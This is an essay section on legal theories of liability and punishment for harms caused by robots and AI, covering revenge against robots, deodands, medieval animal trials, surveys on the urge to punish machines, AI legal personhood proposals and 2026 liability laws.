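Strict liability would compensate victims, but in *Revenge against Robots*, law professor Christina Mulligan (2018) argues that compensation may not be enough. Mulligan imagines a society in which a charity pays everyone who gets hit by a car at least as much as they would get now, and sooner. The driver's insurance premiums don't rise, and the driver may never think about the accident again. Mulligan expects that victims would still feel a nagging frustration. If a learning robot caused the harm, Mulligan thinks the law might have to let victims take revenge on it.

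### Revenge on a gardening robot

Mulligan distinguishes retribution, which gives wrongdoers what they deserve, from revenge, which serves the victim's need for satisfaction. For Mulligan, satisfaction means restoring the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Hurting the wrongdoer is only one way to do this. Many people who sue mainly want an apology, and courts sometimes award a token sum just to declare that the defendant did wrong. Duels could settle a quarrel even when nobody got hurt.

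Mulligan argues that people will probably blame the manufacturer if a robot breaks physically, and may blame the developer if many robots make the same mistake. But suppose a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. Mulligan thinks the robot is then the best candidate for the proximate cause of the damage (the cause direct enough for legal responsibility). A court could still make the maker pay, but victims who are angry with the robot cannot simply choose to get their satisfaction from a company. Mulligan considers their anger as rational as being upset with a dog that bites.

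One objection to punishing robots is that they lack free will and so cannot deserve punishment. Mulligan replies that philosophers have not settled what free will is or whether humans have it. If it only means doing what one intends without outside force, autonomous robots have it almost as much as people do. If robots lack whatever makes humans blameworthy, then a robot is like a rock, which neither deserves punishment nor deserves to escape it. Either way, Mulligan sees no moral reason to spare the robot. This reply only removes an objection, and the reason for punishing robots still has to come from the benefit to their victims.

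Mulligan treats the deodand as a second-best option. The law could let owners keep a robot by paying its value, but Mulligan suspects this would be less satisfying than taking the robot away. The most satisfying outcome might be noxal surrender, in which the owner hands the robot over to the victim, who could then use it or drag it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. If the robot was unique or very expensive, a court might instead have someone examine its code or erase its memory.

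This ranking makes sense, because the deodand entitled the family to nothing and the owner usually kept the horse. The inquest, where local people publicly stated what had caused the death, is the part of the old procedure that best fits Mulligan's argument.

There is little evidence that revenge on a robot would help anyone. One study that Mulligan cites found that revenge satisfied people when its target recognised why it was suffering. A robot may be unable to recognise this in a way that people appreciate, so Mulligan wants an official or the public to recognise the wrong instead. But if most of the satisfaction comes from public recognition, a court could provide it by stating what went wrong, and smashing the robot might add little. Another study found that revenge can prolong people's distress by keeping their minds on whoever they punished. Mulligan concludes that robots should be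 punished if it turns out to help.

Lemley and Casey accept that punishing a robot may make its victim feel better, but they think it is socially wasteful, like kicking a puppy that cannot understand why someone is hurting it. They would limit juries' power to punish robots. They also warn that a robot which already weighs the real costs of its decisions will make worse decisions if it also has to account for punitive damages.

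### The urge to punish a machine

Wilson also thinks that punishing things serves the punisher's feelings, but treats this as a reason not to punish them. The main evidence is Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado's studies on punishing animals. In one study, a shark was going to die whatever the participants wanted, so a painful death could not make anybody safer. Participants were still more willing to accept a painful death for a shark that had killed someone than for an identical shark that had not. In another, the shark had killed either a 10-year-old girl or a 48-year-old paedophile, and participants were far more willing to inflict pain on it if it had killed the girl.

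A shark knows nothing about its victim's character, so Wilson seems right that these answers express a wish for retribution. But the answers concern an animal that people presumably think can suffer. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked about machines in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a scenario from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human did harm, either under supervision or autonomously. They then repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

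Participants wanted to punish the machines less than the humans (an average of 1.42 versus 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 3), and rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54. They doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89 on a second scale, from −2 to 2) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), although they thought it might learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay damages.

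On average, then, people wanted to punish machines but doubted that punishment would work. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to reform the machine. The data give this little support, since participants who thought machines could reform were no keener to punish them than those who did not. Despite these averages, a significant number of people wanted no punishment at all.

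Participants also blamed the manufacturers and other people involved. Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish its machine. Mulligan's argument works only if it would reduce that wish little or not at all.

The philosopher John Danaher calls the underlying problem the retribution gap. As Wilson summarises the argument, people tend to want retribution against whatever agent caused a harm. As automation spreads, robots will cause more harms, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots are not fitting targets for punishment, and often their makers will not be either, because they did nothing culpable. Danaher's critics reply that people can learn to control the urge to punish, or that the gap is dangerous only if it undermines legal and political institutions.

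Judging by the verdicts, the deodand was probably not an early way of filling this gap, even though it applied to accidents, when there was no killer to hang. The jurors who blamed a manure heap for Thomas Ballard's death valued it at nothing, which people who wanted revenge would be unlikely to do. The railway juries were angry, but with companies, and they had plenty of people to blame.

In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) worry about a different gap, between what the law does after an AI causes harm and what the public would find satisfying. They want researchers to find out how large it is. Punishing the AI might not close it, because people may not regard deletion as harming an AI. They also report that the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch rejected punishing AI because they thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, which included deterring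 other developers and expressing condemnation. Abbott and Sarch would instead designate a "responsible person" to face liability for an AI's crimes.

Wilson prefers to regulate developers before they release their systems, and expects this to make later remedies largely unnecessary. That seems too optimistic. Government inspectors did not prevent every railway accident, and people injured by robots will still need a remedy. The law can provide one without punishing the robot.

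### Trials of animals

A better precedent for punishing a machine comes from continental Europe. In 1494, French authorities arrested a pig that had killed a baby in its cradle. Witnesses testified under oath, and the judge sentenced the pig to hang "in detestation and horror of the said crime". Wilson uses this case as an example of how people treated deodands, but it was a criminal trial. An English coroner's jury would have valued the pig without accusing it of anything.

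According to Mulligan, animal trials took place from around the ninth century to the nineteenth. Secular courts usually tried individual animals for killing people, while church courts tried groups of animals as public nuisances. Wilson adds that some animals had lawyers, and that as late as 1926 Kentucky sent a stray German shepherd to the electric chair for attempting to murder a child.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) blur the same distinction in a footnote to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. They write that medieval Europeans sometimes thought harmful animals and objects contained evil spirits, and that such things had "subject status" under the deodand. By "subject" they mean a legal person, as opposed to an object.

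The English inquests do not support punishing robots or making them legal persons. Nobody in Bedford argued that the ladder owed William le Cupere a duty, and the ladder had no chance to defend itself and no money to pay with. When Robert Gerodonis's servant drowned, Gerodonis pleaded for mercy so that he could get his own horse back. In the pig's trial, by contrast, the court acted as if the pig could be guilty.

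A good reply is that the law can act against a thing without deciding whether it has a mind. American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Alexander and colleagues stress that these actions in rem gave the casks and powders no legal standing. The actions were a way to proceed when the owner was absent or unknown. Courts can also order a dangerous dog killed without asking whether it meant to bite.

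Lemley and Casey would allow a "robot death penalty" on similar grounds. If a robot keeps causing unjustified harm and nobody can fix it, a court could have it shut down. They would have courts use this power rarely, because a robot that has learned to do something harmful may also have learned something useful. The owner would be entitled to a hearing, since the robot is valuable property.

This reply works well for measures that prevent harm, but it does not show that a robot can owe anyone a duty. It also departs from the deodand, which applied only to the particular thing that had killed someone. Lemley and Casey would normally destroy every copy of the robot's code, because they think destroying a single copy would make sense only as revenge on that machine.

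### Robots as legal persons

Making a robot a legal person would go further, because the robot could then hold duties in its own name. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional legal persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve, from non-fictional ones, such as humans, whose basic rights the law recognises but did not create. They argue that when a legislature makes a river a person, the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

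They think the law should keep treating the AI systems of 2025 as objects. For some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, they tentatively favour the kind of legal personhood humans have, with rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. Their reason is legal coherence, not a claim that such systems would have feelings. They expect courts to struggle if people want to marry their robots or leave them money while the law still classes the robots as things. This argument concerns hypothetical machines, and the deodand doesn't support it, since nobody suggested that a forfeited cart should have rights.

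In *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, Rivers (2026) makes a bolder proposal about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. She would give them legal personhood and a legal duty not to direct attacks against civilians, even though she assumes that they cannot feel anything. She compares them to employees of a military enterprise. Employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, so the weapon's duty would help to make the organisation behind it liable. Rivers would also strengthen strict product liability, since she regards the weapons as both persons and products.

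The European Parliament's idea of electronic personhood was closer to the company model. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. As Lima and colleagues point out, the proposal concerned compensation, although scholars went on to discuss criminal punishment too. AI and robotics experts denounced the proposal in an open letter.

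Critics objected that robots have no assets and that their personhood could shield humans from liability they deserve. Suppose the delivery robot in the earlier example is a legal person and the restaurant puts $50,000 in its account. If the robot kills a pedestrian and only the robot is liable, her family can collect only $50,000 of the $2 million it is owed. The restaurant's loss would be capped, much as a Roman owner's was under noxal surrender. The law could require the robot to carry $2 million of insurance, but someone else would have to pay the premiums, and the law could just as well require the restaurant or the maker to insure the robot.

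Companies have an incentive to blame the machine even without such a law. Ungless and colleagues describe how Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot's mistakes. The airline lost the case, and the ruling made it as responsible for what the chatbot told customers as for the rest of its website.

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission rejected electronic personhood as unnecessary, because existing people and companies could and should be held responsible for the harm machines cause. This was the better view, because personhood would help victims only if someone other than the robot supplied the money, and the law can already order people and companies to pay.

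### Who is liable in 2026

Legislators have since moved further away from the idea. Utah passed a law in 2024 denying legal personhood to AI. California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A Californian company can therefore no longer use Mulligan's answer to who broke the windows, "the robot", as a defence. The law does not make companies strictly liable, so victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

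Courts also look for a human or a company to hold responsible. Alexander and colleagues cite *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a case about a self-driving system. The court considered the conduct of the driver and the manufacturer and treated the car as an object. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, the plaintiff blamed the company for harm done by its chatbot, and the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible for the chatbot's words, but neither side proposed that the chatbot should pay.

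It is less clear whether an AI model counts as a product, and so whether product liability law covers it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, complains in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that developers exploit this uncertainty. In July, it published model legislation to bring frontier AI companies under the states' existing product liability rules. Some federal bills would also make developers liable for certain outputs, according to the National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

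Scholars disagree about how strict the rules should be. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for every AI harm, but acknowledges its appeal because a victim may find it very hard to prove that a neural network made of billions of inscrutable numbers is defective. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would widen the law of negligence to cover financial or emotional injuries caused by a model that behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. The model's behaviour would then matter a great deal in court, but the case would be against a company.
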